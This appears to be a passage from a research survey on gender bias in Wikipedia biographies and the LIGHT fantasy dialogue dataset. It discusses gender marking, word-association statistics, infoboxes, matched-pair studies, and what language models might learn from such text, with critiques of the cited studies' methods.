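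Neither dataset includes Wikipedia biographies or invented dialogue, so there is little evidence about those. There is even less about naming a woman through her husband, as in "Mrs John Smith". Some characters in LIGHT are known only as somebody's wife, but there seems to be no systematic count of such cases. The closest evidence for Wikipedia is probably Huq and Ciampaglia's finding that editors merged some women's articles into men's biographies or redirected them there, so a search for one of these women leads to an article about a man.

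### When stating gender is informative

Readers sometimes need to know someone's gender. For example, women and men play international football on separate teams, so an encyclopedia has to distinguish the teams. That justifies writing "men's" in one article title as much as "women's" in the other.

One defence of marking only one gender is that it saves words. If nine in ten people in an occupation are men, a reader who doesn't know someone's gender will guess "man" and usually be right. Information theory measures the information in a statement as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the reader gave it beforehand. Learning that the person is a woman therefore provides 3.3 bits of information, compared with 0.15 for a man. By this argument, writers should mark whichever gender is rarer. They sometimes do mark men. Reagle mentions, for example, that Wikipedia kept male beauty pageants separate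 from "beauty pageants".

This argument doesn't justify the German titles. About 85% of nurses in Germany were women, so readers would expect a nurse to be a woman, but Wikipedia's article used the male title, and the female form redirected to it. The argument is also weak for American novelists, because so many of them are women that readers can't safely assume a novelist is a man.

The novelists are a harder case because some readers found the women's category useful. The harm came mainly from removing women from the general list. *Dear Wikipedia Editors* (The Rumpus, 2013) quotes Filipacchi's concern that people looking for someone to hire, honour or read might not notice that the first page of "American novelists" included far more men than women. Keeping the women in both categories would solve that problem and preserve the list that Henry wanted.

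It would still leave a smaller asymmetry, because only the women would have a category that states their gender. An editor who commented on Henry's post said that French Wikipedia avoids this by creating categories for both women and men, as it does for French alpine skiers. Another solution is to give each article separate tags, such as "novelist" and "woman", and let readers search for any combination, but Reagle notes that Wikipedia was not built to work this way.

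### What a model could learn from marking

Gender marking in the training text could affect a language model in two ways. If articles about "the national football team" mostly contain men's names, a model will learn to continue that phrase with men's names, which would make men the default when a prompt doesn't mention gender. If writers specify that an engineer is female more often than they specify that one is male, a model will also learn to write "female engineer" more often than "male engineer". A count of gendered words could then miss the male default, because this marking would add female words to the model's output.

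Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with "men's" added to terms that state gender only in their women's version. They could then compare how the two models continue prompts that don't mention gender. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

The closest work is on translation. The English word "nurse" can refer to a woman or a man, but an Italian translator has to choose between "infermiera" for a woman and "infermiere" for a man. In the 2021 workshop proceedings, Vanmassenhove and Monti warn that translation programs can systematically output one gender with no notice to the user that it was assumed. They took 694 English sentences from talks, labelled the people in them as female, male or ambiguous, and supplied alternative Italian translations for the ambiguous cases. For example, a sentence about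 two nurses of unknown gender has at least four correct translations.

A test set like this can show which gender a translation program treats as the default, but not whether the program learned that default from gender marking or from the numbers of women and men in its training text.

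## What biographies say about women and men

Women's biographies on Wikipedia are about as long as men's. *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) reported that the average English biography in 2014 had 6,013 characters for women and 5,955 for men. Among the American biology professors whose coverage has recently reversed, women's biographies are longer than those of men with the same h-index, a score that combines publications and citations. Bayer and Czarking0 add that women's biographies get as many views and edits as men's, after allowing for rank, seniority and research output. The clearer differences are in the words and facts the articles contain.

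### Scoring words by gender

Counting how many pages use a word is misleading when most pages are about men. Suppose that 155 of 1,000 biographies are about women, and that "married" occurs in 31 of these and in 85 of the 845 about men. More of the men's biographies use the word, but it appears in 20% of the women's biographies and about 10% of the men's.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) takes account of this. It compares how often a word and a gender occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

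PMI(gender, word) = ln [ P(gender, word) / (P(gender) × P(word)) ]

In the example, "married" occurs on 116 of the 1,000 pages, so P(word) is 0.116. If gender made no difference, the proportion of pages that are about a woman and use the word would be 0.155 × 0.116, or about 0.018. The actual proportion is 0.031, so the PMI for women is ln(0.031/0.018), about +0.54. The same calculation for men gives −0.14. A PMI of zero would mean the word is equally common on pages about women and men.

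The two scores are not directly comparable. A word that occurred only on women's pages would score 1.86 for women, but a word that occurred only on men's pages would score just 0.17 for men, because most of the biographies are about men. Researchers therefore rank words separately for each gender. They also have to exclude rare words, since a word that occurs on a single page automatically gets the highest possible score for that person's gender. Graells-Garrido and colleagues kept only words found in at least 1% of women's or men's biographies.

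### Family, sport and politics

Graells-Garrido and colleagues applied PMI to the opening summaries of English biographies, where editors choose what matters most about a person. The highest-scoring terms for women were "actress", "women's", "female" and "her husband". "First woman", "her mother" and "née" were also in the top 15. The men's list began with "played", "footballer who", "football" and "league", and most of the other terms were also about sport.

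Many of these terms name occupations, and differences in occupation could explain much of the contrast. "Her husband" is also an unfair test of interest in marriage, because the phrase would rarely appear in a man's biography anyway. Comparing it with "his wife" in men's biographies would be fairer. "Children", which applies equally to both, appeared in 4.5% of women's summaries and 1.8% of men's. But "daughter" appeared in 6.8% of women's summaries and "son" in 7.0% of men's, which gives no sign that editors identify women by their parents more often.

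The researchers also grouped words using a standard psychological dictionary and tested 20 categories. Two differed significantly in the summaries, with words about thinking more frequent for men and words about sex more frequent for women. Graells-Garrido and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of objectification, which counts ignoring someone's experience and feelings as a sign of treating them as an object. The categories are weak support for that connection, because the most common "thinking" words were "became", "known" and "made", and the most common "sexual" word was "love", which may often come from the titles of films and songs. With 20 tests, one false positive would also be unsurprising.

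In a 2015 study, Wagner and colleagues compared biographies in six language editions of Wikipedia. They trained a program to guess a subject's gender from the words of the article, and native speakers then sorted the 150 most useful words in each language into categories. The categories came partly from the Finkbeiner test, a checklist for journalists who profile women in science. A profile fails if it mentions, for example, that the scientist is a woman, what her husband does or how she arranges childcare. Of the words that indicated a woman, between 23% and 32% were about family, relationships or gender, compared with between 0% and 4% of the words that indicated a man.

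On English Wikipedia, "husband" was 9.2 times as frequent in articles about women as in articles about men, and "divorced" was 4.4 times as frequent. The ratio for "divorced" was 4.7 in German, 4.8 in Russian and 4.2 in Spanish, Italian and French. These ratios compare rates within each gender. Wagner and colleagues misread the English one when they write that an article mentioning divorce is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than a man. Only 12% of the people on their largest list were women, so if the ratio holds for that list, about 63% of its articles that mention divorce are about men.

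The words "female" and "woman" were also strong signs that an article was about a woman, but "man" and "masculine" were not signs that an article was about a man. Articles thus mark women's gender in the body text, as they do in titles and categories. Advice to editors in The Signpost (2020) cites this result under the heading "Male is not the default".

The Russian and English editions had the strongest differences in wording. Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between the ranking of the six languages and an international index of gender inequality in the countries where they are spoken. Six languages are too few to establish whether the two are related, especially since people in very different countries write the Spanish and English editions. Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) extended the measurement of gender bias in Wikipedia text to nine languages, including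 Chinese, Arabic, Urdu and Wolof. They found that much of the software needed for this work is poor or missing for many languages.

### Older and more recent subjects

The differences may partly reflect history, since a woman born in 1820 had few ways of becoming known except through her family. In 2016, Wagner and colleagues therefore divided English biographies by the subject's year of birth. They took the 200 words and two-word phrases with the highest PMI for each gender and sorted them by topic:

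| Subjects | Family | Gender | Relationships | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men born before 1900 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 98% |
| Women born before 1900 | 5% | 7% | 3% | 85% |
| Men born since 1900 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 97% |
| Women born since 1900 | 3% | 4.5% | 2% | 90.5% |

These are percentages of the 200 terms, so they don't show how much of an article is about family. Among people born before 1900, the strongest term for women was "her husband", and the top three for men were "served", "elected" and "politician". Among people born later, the strongest terms were "actress" for women and "played" for men.

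Wagner and colleagues found that the difference in topics was statistically significant only for people born before 1900. For people born later, the chi-square value was 5.43 and the p-value was 0.14, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in seven if gender made no difference.

That calculation appears to understate the evidence. Using the percentages as counts gives almost exactly 5.43, but this treats 200 terms as 100. With the actual counts, an ordinary test gives about 9.2 and a p-value near 0.03. Some of the counts are too small for the test to be reliable, so this doesn't establish a difference either. The table is better evidence of a smaller gap for recent subjects than of no gap.

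It is hard to tell whether the remaining gap originates with Wikipedia's editors. Wagner and colleagues argue that the differences in language must come from the editors, because Wikipedia expects them to write in their own words. This is reasonable for the choice of adjectives but less convincing for topics, because an editor who rewords a newspaper profile will still mention the divorce if the profile does. They concede elsewhere in the study that biased sources can influence which facts editors consider important.

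### Infoboxes

Many biographies have an infobox, a table beside the opening text that lists facts such as the subject's date of birth. Search engines and databases can read these tables more easily than prose, so what editors put in them spreads beyond Wikipedia.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues compared 340 infobox fields and reported significant differences in 12. These are some of them:

| Field | Men | Women |
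|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 1.56% | 6.86% |
| Birth name | 4.01% | 11.46% |
| Occupation | 12.52% | 23.28% |
| Team | 14.06% | 1.97% |
| Year of death | 44.68% | 25.45% |

Most of the differences between women's and men's infoboxes have simple explanations. Most athletes on Wikipedia are men, and athletes' infoboxes list teams but have no separate field for occupation, so team fields are more common for men and occupation fields for women. Women with biographies are more often still alive. Birth names are often listed for performers who use a stage name and for women who changed their surname when they married.

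The researchers found no such explanation for "spouse". They considered whether artists might be more likely than athletes to marry someone notable, but 45% of the biographies with a "spouse" field had only the general label "person". Infobox design may still account for some of the gap, if athletes' infoboxes have no field for a spouse.

In 2016, Wagner and colleagues reported that women were significantly more likely than men to have a "spouse" field only among people born since 1900, with figures of 3.47% for women and 0.74% for men. For people born earlier, the figures were 1.51% and 0.44%. This contrast between periods is unreliable because the same table gives a date of death for only 15% of men born before 1900, though nearly all of them had died by 2014. The earlier study found a date of death for 33% of men of all periods. The percentages in the 2016 table may be shares of all men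 and all women, not of those born in each period. If so, they understate the "spouse" gap among people born before 1900, because a smaller share of women than of men on Wikipedia were born then.

The significance tests have the same flaw as the one for topics, since they appear to use a sample size of 100 instead of hundreds of thousands. A gap of 5 percentage points across 893,380 biographies is far too large to be due to chance.

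The Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes research on artists and scientists in which women's infoboxes were less comprehensive than men's. A woman's infobox could therefore list more relatives but fewer achievements than a man's, though nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

### Praise and criticism

Two biographies can report the same facts about a person and still give different impressions. One theory of how this happens is linguistic intergroup bias, which the psychologist Anne Maass and her colleagues proposed in 1989. It holds that people generalise about the merits of their own group and describe its faults as isolated events, and do the opposite for outsiders. Someone might write that a friend "failed in this play" but that a stranger "is a bad actor". Since most Wikipedia editors are men, the theory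 predicts more generalised praise in men's biographies and more generalised criticism in women's.

Wagner and colleagues tested this in 2016 by treating adjectives as a sign of generalisation. They used a list of positive and negative words, and software that identifies parts of speech, to calculate two ratios for the opening summaries:

r₊ = A₊/W₊ and r₋ = A₋/W₋

Here W₊ is the number of positive words and A₊ is the number of those that are adjectives. W₋ and A₋ are the same counts for negative words. Adjectives made up 27.96% of the positive words about men and 25.53% of those about women. They made up 13.47% of the negative words about men and 13.69% of those about women. Wagner and colleagues describe adjectives as almost 9% more likely to be used for men's positive traits and 1.62% more likely to be used for women's negative ones.

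Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but very small. Of every 1,000 negative words, about two more are adjectives in the women's summaries than in the men's. The effect size (Cohen's w) was 0.04 for positive words and 0.005 for negative ones, and even 0.1 is conventionally considered small. With so much text, a difference far too slight for a reader to notice can still be statistically significant.

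The pattern also held in a regression that controlled for the subject's profession and century of birth, using about 50,000 longer summaries. But the measure could also be distorted by the word "won", which Graells-Garrido and colleagues found in 13.0% of women's summaries and 8.7% of men's. If the list counts "won" as positive, each statement that someone won a prize lowers the proportion of adjectives among the positive words, even though it is praise. The test also didn't use the gender of the editors who wrote each summary, so it can't show that men and women write differently about their own group, which is the theory's central claim.

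*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) is about the genders that language models associate with different kinds of words. Across 12 models, verbs and adverbs were more strongly associated with men than nouns were, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Adjectives were abstract but had no such association with men. This suggests that abstract words are too varied for adjectives to represent them all, but it doesn't contradict the 2016 result, which concerned how editors use adjectives to praise and criticise.

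### Marriage in the career section

Wikipedia placed the marriage of Loretta Young and Grant Withers under career on her page and under personal life on his. This example comes from the main study of events in biographies, for which Sun and Peng collected pages on 10,412 celebrities: actors, writers, comedians, artists, chefs, dancers, podcasters and musicians. They extracted 4,425 career sections and 3,429 personal life sections, and compared equal numbers of women and men from the same occupation.

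An event in this study is something that happens, usually expressed by a verb such as "marry" or a noun such as "wedding". Sun and Peng found events with a program trained on news articles. To check the program, two volunteers labelled the events in 10,508 sentences by hand. About 93% of the events the program reported were real, and it found about 90% of all the events in the text.

They then ranked the events by odds ratio. If an event occurs m times among the M events in men's sections and f times among the F events in women's, the odds ratio is

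OR = [m/(M − m)] / [f/(F − f)]

An odds ratio above 1 means the event is more typical of men. If marriages account for 10 of every 1,000 events in men's sections and 30 of every 1,000 in women's, the odds ratio is about 0.33.

The program might detect weddings more readily in sentences with women's names, which would distort the ranking. Sun and Peng therefore took sentences in which the program had correctly found an event and made 100 versions of each, half with women's names and half with men's, changing the pronouns to match. They measured how often the program still found the event and adjusted its counts accordingly. If it finds only 80% of the weddings in women's sections, for example, dividing the count by 0.8 corrects for the missing ones.

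Sun and Peng say that they used recall, the proportion of real events that a program finds. Their printed formula instead divides by TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. This is precision, the proportion of reported events that are real. Recall would need false negatives, the events that the program missed. Dividing by precision would inflate the count further whenever the program reported weddings that were not there. The formula is probably a misprint, since every test sentence contained the event and could therefore reveal misses. In any case, the program performed about equally well for women and men on most events, and Sun and Peng adjusted only those where its performance differed by more than 0.05.

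These were the five events most typical of each gender in the career sections of five occupations:

| Occupation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | divorce, marriage, involve, organize, wedding | argue, election, protest, rise, shoot |
| Actors | divorce, wedding, guest, name, commit | support, arrest, war, sue, trial |
| Comedians | birth, eliminate, wedding, relocate, partner | enjoy, hear, cause, buy, conceive |
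| Dancers | married, marriage, depart, arrive, organize | drop, team, choreograph, explore, break |
| Chefs | hire, meet, debut, eliminate, sign | include, focus, explore, award, raise |

"Married" was also in the top five for female podcasters. Sun and Peng conclude that Wikipedia mixes women's personal lives with their careers but does not do this for men.

The lists are short, and any ranking has a top five, even if the differences are due to chance. Sun and Peng don't give the odds ratios or any margin of error. Only 30 male artists and 39 female musicians had career sections, so comparisons with equal numbers of men and women could use at most 30 artists and 39 musicians of each gender. The researchers did check that the listed events were not rare. For writers, they were among the most frequent 10% of events for the gender they were typical of, and the most frequent 40% for the other.

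Marriage, weddings or divorce appeared in the women's top five for writers, actors, comedians, podcasters and dancers, but none of them appeared in the men's top ten for any of the eight occupations. This repetition across occupations is more persuasive than any one list, because random variation is unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern.

The meaning of the pattern is less clear. "Arrest", "war" and "trial" may be typical of male actors' career sections because those sections describe film plots, and some of the actresses' weddings may be fictional too. Some real marriages also belong in a career section. Baskin's led directly to a change of job, so moving it elsewhere would make her career harder to follow. To show that editors misplace women's marriages, researchers would need to read the passages and judge whether each one was relevant, or collect many more pairs like Young and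 Withers.

There is little evidence of men's achievements being mixed into their personal life sections. Dancers were the only men for whom "award" was among the most typical events in those sections. The usual pattern was reversed for chefs, with "birth", "divorce" and "wedding" more typical of men's personal life sections than of women's.

Sun and Peng also argue that events reveal gender differences better than ordinary words. They used a test that measures how closely two sets of words are associated with words such as "she" and "he" in general English text, on a scale from −2 to 2. The events for writers scored 1.51, whereas all the words in writers' career sections scored −0.17. But the comparison favours events, because they had selected the events for being typical of one gender and had not selected the other words.

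Most of the celebrities were entertainers, whose marriages attract a lot of press coverage. Sun and Peng chose celebrities because their pages are easy to obtain and many people edit them. The results may not apply to scientists or judges. They also provide little evidence about politicians, despite the words "Men Are Elected" in the title, and "election" was typical of male writers and podcasters.

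### Guessing gender from adjectives

Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés (2022), in *Wikigender*, tested whether a program could tell a woman's biography from a man's by its adjectives alone. They started with 1,383,430 opening summaries from the English Wikipedia of November 2019. They kept the 100 most common occupations and chose equal numbers of women and men from each, which left 187,698 biographies. The program's only input was which of 114 common adjectives each summary contained. They trained it on 70% of the biographies to give each adjective a weight, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different samples.

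The program was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is consistent but slight, and a reader who saw only these adjectives would usually have little idea of the subject's gender. Within most fields of work, accuracy was between 55% and 60%, and highest for business and law. In religion, modelling and the military, it was not reliably better than guessing, perhaps because the program had fewer biographies to learn from.

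The researchers replaced words that give away gender, so that "actor" and "actress" became the same word, and then added common nouns, which raised accuracy to 62.9%. "Marriage", "spouse", "child", "model" and "dancer" were associated with women, and "footballer", "war" and "officer" with men. The word most strongly associated with women was "person", which the researchers had substituted for both "man" and "woman". This is further evidence of marking, since summaries call a female subject a "woman" more often than they call a male subject a "man".

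The program treated "midfielder" as a sign of a woman, although the word occurred more often in men's summaries. A word's weight also depends on the words that appear with it. "Midfielder" usually appears alongside "football" and "footballer", which the program already treated as strong signs of a man, and the weight for "midfielder" partly offset theirs.

Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés also claim that Wikipedia describes women more subjectively, but across all the adjectives, the proportions of strongly and weakly subjective words were very similar for women and men. The difference was larger among the five adjectives most indicative of each gender. Those for women were "beautiful", "profit", "cross", "creative" and "romantic", and those for men were "offensive", "certain", "hard", "defensive" and "diplomatic". According to a published word list, four of the women's adjectives are strongly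 subjective and all five of the men's are weakly subjective or neutral. However, "offensive" and "defensive" probably describe positions in American football, and "profit" is not an adjective unless it comes from "non-profit".

In 2016, Wagner and colleagues used the same word list to test praise and criticism. The list counts "offensive" and "defensive" as negative words, so articles about football players would have made criticism of men look more generalised than it was. This error would have reduced the difference they found, so the real difference may be larger.

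Wikigender's data are seven years old, and recent studies have focused on other questions. *Wikipedia’s front page ten years evolution* (2025), for example, examined 22,924 biographies from the front pages of the English and Spanish editions to see which kinds of people editors selected. It is still unknown whether women's biographies written since 2019 mention husbands and children as often as older ones do.

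## Whether the differences remain between comparable people

Some gender differences in word lists would arise even if editors wrote about women and men in the same way. In the 2014 data of Graells-Garrido and colleagues, athletes made up about 23% of the men and 12% of the women. Suppose half of the articles about athletes of each gender contain the word "league", and no other articles do. The word would then appear in about 11% of men's biographies and 6% of women's, and PMI would rank it as a male word.

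Women and men on Wikipedia differ in occupation, which also affects the words in their articles, so a difference between occupations can look like a difference in how editors treat the two genders. This problem is called confounding. Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés found that men outnumbered women in every group of occupations they plotted except modelling, which had five women for every man.

In their 2016 tests of fame and praise, Wagner and colleagues used regression to control for profession and date of birth. This method requires researchers to list every relevant trait in advance. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead pairs each woman with a similar man, producing two sets of articles that researchers can read or compare in any way they like.

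### How matching works

Field and colleagues started with English biographies of living people from March 2020. They excluded very short articles and those that editors had labelled as stubs, or unfinished, which left 444,045 biographies. They took gender mainly from Wikidata and treated people listed simply as "female" or "male" as cisgender, meaning not transgender.

A program then looked for the man most similar to each woman, using Wikipedia's categories as a list of traits. Simply choosing the man who shares the most categories with her would give "Living people" as much weight as "American short story writers". It would also favour men with many categories, whose articles tend to be longer, and so distort any comparison of length.

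To solve the first problem, the researchers gave rare categories more weight. If n of N articles belong to a category, its weight in the usual version of this method is ln(N/n), so a category that includes everyone has a weight of zero. To solve the second, they divided each man's score by a number that grows with k, his number of categories:

(1 − s) × 9.3 + s × k

Here 9.3 is the average number of categories per article, and s sets the strength of the correction. With s = 1 the program would divide by k, which favours men with very few categories. After trials, the researchers chose s = 0.3, so the formula becomes 6.51 + 0.3k.

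In an invented example with 100,000 biographies, a woman belongs to "American poets", "Yale University alumni" and "Guggenheim Fellows", which have 1,000 members each, and to "Poets from Alaska", which has 10. The first three categories each have a weight of ln 100, or 4.6, and the last has a weight of ln 10,000, or 9.2. When a man is compared with her, the weight of a shared category counts once for each of them, so the category adds the square of its weight to his score. That is 21.2 for each of the first three categories and 84.8 for "Poets from Alaska".

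| Man | His categories | Shared with her | Score | Divided by k | Divided by 6.51 + 0.3k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Poets, Yale, Guggenheim | 63.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| B | 8 | Poets, Alaska | 106.0 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| C | 3 | Alaska | 84.8 | 28.3 | 11.4 |

Counting shared categories would select A, and dividing by k would select C. The partial correction selects B, another American poet from Alaska. The researchers also dropped any pair that shared fewer than two categories, so choosing C would have removed the woman from the study.

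The paper describes the score as a cosine similarity, but a cosine similarity would cancel any correction for the number of categories. The example therefore uses a plain sum of products, which is probably closer to what the program computed.

To test the method, Field and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 articles at random and found matches for them. The two groups should have been alike, so any difference had to come from the matching. The partial correction gave the best results overall, though article length differed slightly more between the matched groups than between two groups drawn at random.

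Only 64,828 of the 108,915 women had a close enough match. The others probably include many whose categories state their gender, since a woman in "American women novelists" can't share that category with a man. The results therefore apply only to the women whose entries most resemble men's.

### Words, length and languages

Field and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with each gender, using a score similar to PMI. These were the top words:

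| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Before matching | he, his, season, him, League, club | her, she, women, actress, husband |
| After matching | he, his, him, himself, wife, Men | her, she, women, husband, female |

Matching removed the sports terms from the top of the men's list. Further down, both the men's and women's lists had more specific sports terms, such as "NBA" for men and "WTA" (Women's Tennis Association) for women.

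"Husband" remained after matching, but this is weak evidence that editors pay more attention to women's marriages, as it was in the unmatched lists. A word that applies equally to both genders, such as "married", would be a better test.

The articles also differed in other ways:

| Average per article | Women | Matched men |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 669 | 792 |
| Edits | 126 | 147 |
| Age in months | 111 | 129 |
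| Language editions | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Articles about women were 16% shorter than articles about men and had 14% fewer edits. They were also newer, and dividing the average number of edits by the average age gives 1.14 edits a month for both genders. These averages are no evidence that editors neglect articles about women once they exist. Age may also explain some of the difference in length, but articles don't grow at a steady rate, so it is hard to say how much.

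### Why earlier studies found longer articles about women

Several earlier studies had found the opposite. In 2015, Wagner and colleagues reported that the median article was longer for women than for men on all three of their lists of notable people. On the largest list, the medians were 458 words for women and 412 for men. The researchers suggested that editors had worked to improve coverage of women, or that the lists included some less notable men but only very notable women.

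The earlier evidence was less consistent than this suggests. Graells-Garrido and colleagues found a difference of about 1%, and it varied by occupation. Women's articles were longer among athletes and politicians, men's were longer among judges, and there was no significant difference among artists or scientists. Field and colleagues also cite Reagle and Rhue for the finding that articles about women are longer, but Reagle and Rhue reported no consistent difference. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Langrock and González-Bailón found that men's pages tend to be longer, except where editing events had produced fuller articles about women.

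Field and colleagues list several differences from earlier studies that might explain the reversal. Their study used matching, excluded stubs and included only living people. Wikipedia had also changed, partly because editors responded to earlier research by adding missing articles about women. If many of those newer articles were short, they would have lowered the average length of women's articles.

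Matching can change a result about article length. Before matching, articles about African Americans averaged 902 words and those in the comparison group averaged 711. After matching, the averages were 943 and 959, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The men matched with women also had longer articles, averaging 792 words compared with 628 for the whole sample. This may be because the women's occupations tend to have longer articles, or because the program still favoured men with fuller entries. Field and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so we cannot tell which caused the reversal.

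### Transgender and non-binary people

Field and colleagues also matched transgender and non-binary people with cisgender men:

| Group | Pairs | Words (group / matched men) | Languages (group / matched men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 127 | 1,087 / 915 | 7.8 / 5.9 |
| Transgender women | 134 | 1,115 / 837 | 8.3 / 5.5 |
| Transgender men | 53 | 653 / 871 | 3.9 / 5.8 |

Articles about non-binary people and transgender women were available in significantly more languages than articles about their matches. They were also longer, but this difference was not statistically significant, and a few very long articles can shift the average of such small groups. The figures for transgender men are even less certain because there were only 53 pairs.

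The "Personal Life" section took up 8.5% of the average article about a non-binary person, compared with 2.7% for the matched men. For transgender women, it took up 7.3%, compared with 1.9% for their matched men. These sections often discuss gender identity. Field and colleagues suggest that this may be "othering", or singling people out as departing from a norm. This treatment resembles the marking of women in titles and categories.

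Another possible explanation is that a person's transition was an important event in their life, or the reason newspapers wrote about them, and the matched man's life has no equivalent. Transgender women may also have to be better known than others to get a Wikipedia article. To separate these explanations, someone would have to read the articles and their sources, which is feasible with so few people.

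### African American women

Studying gender and race separately can hide differences in how African American women are described, so Field and colleagues compared them with three other groups of Americans. They identified race mainly from Wikipedia categories, but editors rarely categorise anyone as white. For example, Barack Obama is in "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush is in "Governors of Texas". For the white group, the researchers therefore used Americans whose categories and Wikidata entries gave no sign of another race, and estimated that about 90% of them were white.

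African American women had articles in 1.29 fewer languages than comparable women from this mostly white group, but in 0.48 more than comparable men from that group. Their English articles were no shorter than those of the comparable women.

Women had articles in 0.7 fewer languages than matched men, and African Americans in 0.6 fewer than matched Americans in the mostly white group. If these gaps added up, African American women would have articles in 1.3 fewer languages than men in the mostly white group, but the actual result was different. One reason may be that the figure for women covers all nationalities, and American women may be unusually well known abroad.

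### What matching removes

Matching people by occupation is appropriate for judging whether editors treat a female senator differently from a male one. But it also removes the effect of whatever kept other women out of the Senate. A description of how Wikipedia presents women as a group should include that effect.

It also matters for language models, which train on the whole encyclopedia. Their training data includes articles about the many male footballers for whom there is no comparable woman, and about the 44,087 women whom the program could not match. A model can therefore learn to associate "league" with "he" even if no editor has ever treated a female player unfairly. The unmatched word lists are a better guide to what a model might learn than the matched lists, which are more useful for finding what editors might need to correct.

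The categories may themselves be biased, since editors assign them. If nobody had added "Guggenheim Fellows" to the poet's article, the program would be less likely to match her with another fellow and might choose a less distinguished man with a shorter article. That would make the gap in length look smaller than it is. Field and colleagues reply that a trait no editor listed as a category probably did not influence how editors wrote the article. They saw no evidence of systematic differences in how editors assign categories, but acknowledge that their method can't detect such differences.

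Categories also reflect little of how successful someone is. Two poets can have the same categories even if one has published twice as many books and received many more reviews.

Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that results for matched pairs may not apply to other articles either. They point out that Wikipedia has stricter rules for biographies of living people, the only kind that Field and colleagues studied.

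### Editors, sources and history

A difference between matched articles, such as presenting a woman as less powerful than a male colleague, can have three origins. Editors may make different choices when writing about women and men. The newspapers and books they rely on may already describe women and men differently. Or the women's lives may have been different because they had fewer opportunities, even compared with men in the same occupation.

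Early research focused on Wikipedia's editors, after a 2008 survey suggested that at least 80% of them were men. More recent work has paid more attention to inequality outside Wikipedia, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026).

Wikipedia's rules make it harder to separate editors' bias from their sources' bias. Its neutrality policy requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence, and a reliable source may still be biased. An editor who gives a woman's divorce as much space as the newspapers did may be following the policy. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to distinguish bias in what the media cover from bias in how editors select sources, because the two need different remedies.

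One way to tell whether Wikipedia editors introduced a difference is to compare articles with the sources they cite. Suppose newspaper profiles mention marriage for 60% of women and 30% of men. If the articles have the same percentages, the editors have passed on an existing difference. If the profiles instead mentioned marriage equally often for both but the articles did not, the editors would have introduced the difference. Researchers would also need to check reliable sources that editors chose not to cite, because their selection could be biased.

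It is difficult to hold sources constant with a single score. In their study of deletions, Lemieux and colleagues tried to do so by measuring academics' presence in the news. They checked this measure against the number of Google results for each person's name and occupation. XOR'easter objects that such searches miss much of what appears in books and paywalled journals, and disadvantage people whom the press covers in other languages. Two academics with the same score could therefore have very different sources available for an article.

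Researchers can estimate the effect of unequal history by comparing Wikipedia with the world outside it. Zhang and Terveen (2021) designed a study to compare the proportions of women and men in each profession with those in Wikidata. If women are 20% of a profession and 20% of its members in Wikidata, the imbalance in Wikidata matches the one in the profession. The comparison doesn't explain why so few women work in the profession, or show whether those who do are equally likely to reach its senior posts.

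Researchers can also compare people who hold the same office. *Filling in the Blanks* (2025) reports that Hollink and colleagues did this for members of the European Parliament. Gender differences in the members' Wikidata descriptions were mostly associated with country of citizenship and did not appear to be a sign of gender bias. Had the researchers ignored citizenship, they could have mistaken a difference between countries for bias among editors.

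Field and colleagues found 912 African Americans who, like their matches, had articles in Spanish as well as English. In Spanish, the African Americans' articles were significantly shorter, averaging 660 words compared with 824 for their matches. In English, their articles were slightly longer than their matches', but not significantly. The facts of their lives can't explain a gap that exists in only one language, but Spanish-language newspapers might, if they wrote less about the African Americans.

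*Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (Park, Yan and colleagues, 2020) used this design to study wording, comparing 1,340 biographies of LGBT people with matched controls in English, Spanish and Russian. A program used the verbs in the articles to rate how powerful, active and favourable each person appeared. For example, the English article on the mathematician Alan Turing says that he "accepted" hormone injections after his prosecution for being gay, whereas the Spanish article uses a verb meaning "chose" and the Russian article uses one meaning "preferred".

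LGBT people scored significantly higher than their controls on all three measures in English and significantly lower on all three in Russian. In Spanish they scored lower, but only the difference in how active they appeared was significant. The controls are needed because Russian verbs might sound more negative about everyone, not only LGBT people.

The program made many errors, and Park and colleagues recommend it mainly for finding articles for people to read. They found, for instance, that the Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones described threats and an attack after he announced that he was HIV-positive. The English article mentioned his HIV status but not the threats or the attack.

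The same approach could test whether editors give women's marriages more attention than men's. If women's articles mentioned marriage more often than matched men's articles in one language but not in another, the editors or sources in the first language would be the likely cause. A similar gap in every language would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the women's lives, from sources that all the editions share, or from editors translating one another's articles.

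## Characters, personas and dialogue in LIGHT

Crowdworkers invented the characters in LIGHT, so any difference between the game's women and men must come from the writers, their instructions or their ideas about fantasy. A Wikipedia biography, by contrast, may contain a great deal about a woman's husband because of its editors, their sources or her life. In one LIGHT dialogue, a queen says that she spends her days doing embroidery and talking with the ladies, though no historical fact required the worker to write that.

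### How workers built the game

Urbanek and colleagues divided the writing into steps, most of which used text from earlier ones:

1. The researchers chose 37 types of place. Workers wrote 663 locations of these types, each with a description and a backstory.
2. Workers listed the characters and objects in each location. The form accepted only entries that shared words with the location's text.
3. Workers reduced each entry to a single character, so that "Sneaky Thieves who stole the gold" became "Sneaky Thief", and wrote a persona.
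4. Workers read the persona, then described the character and listed what he, she or it carried and wore.
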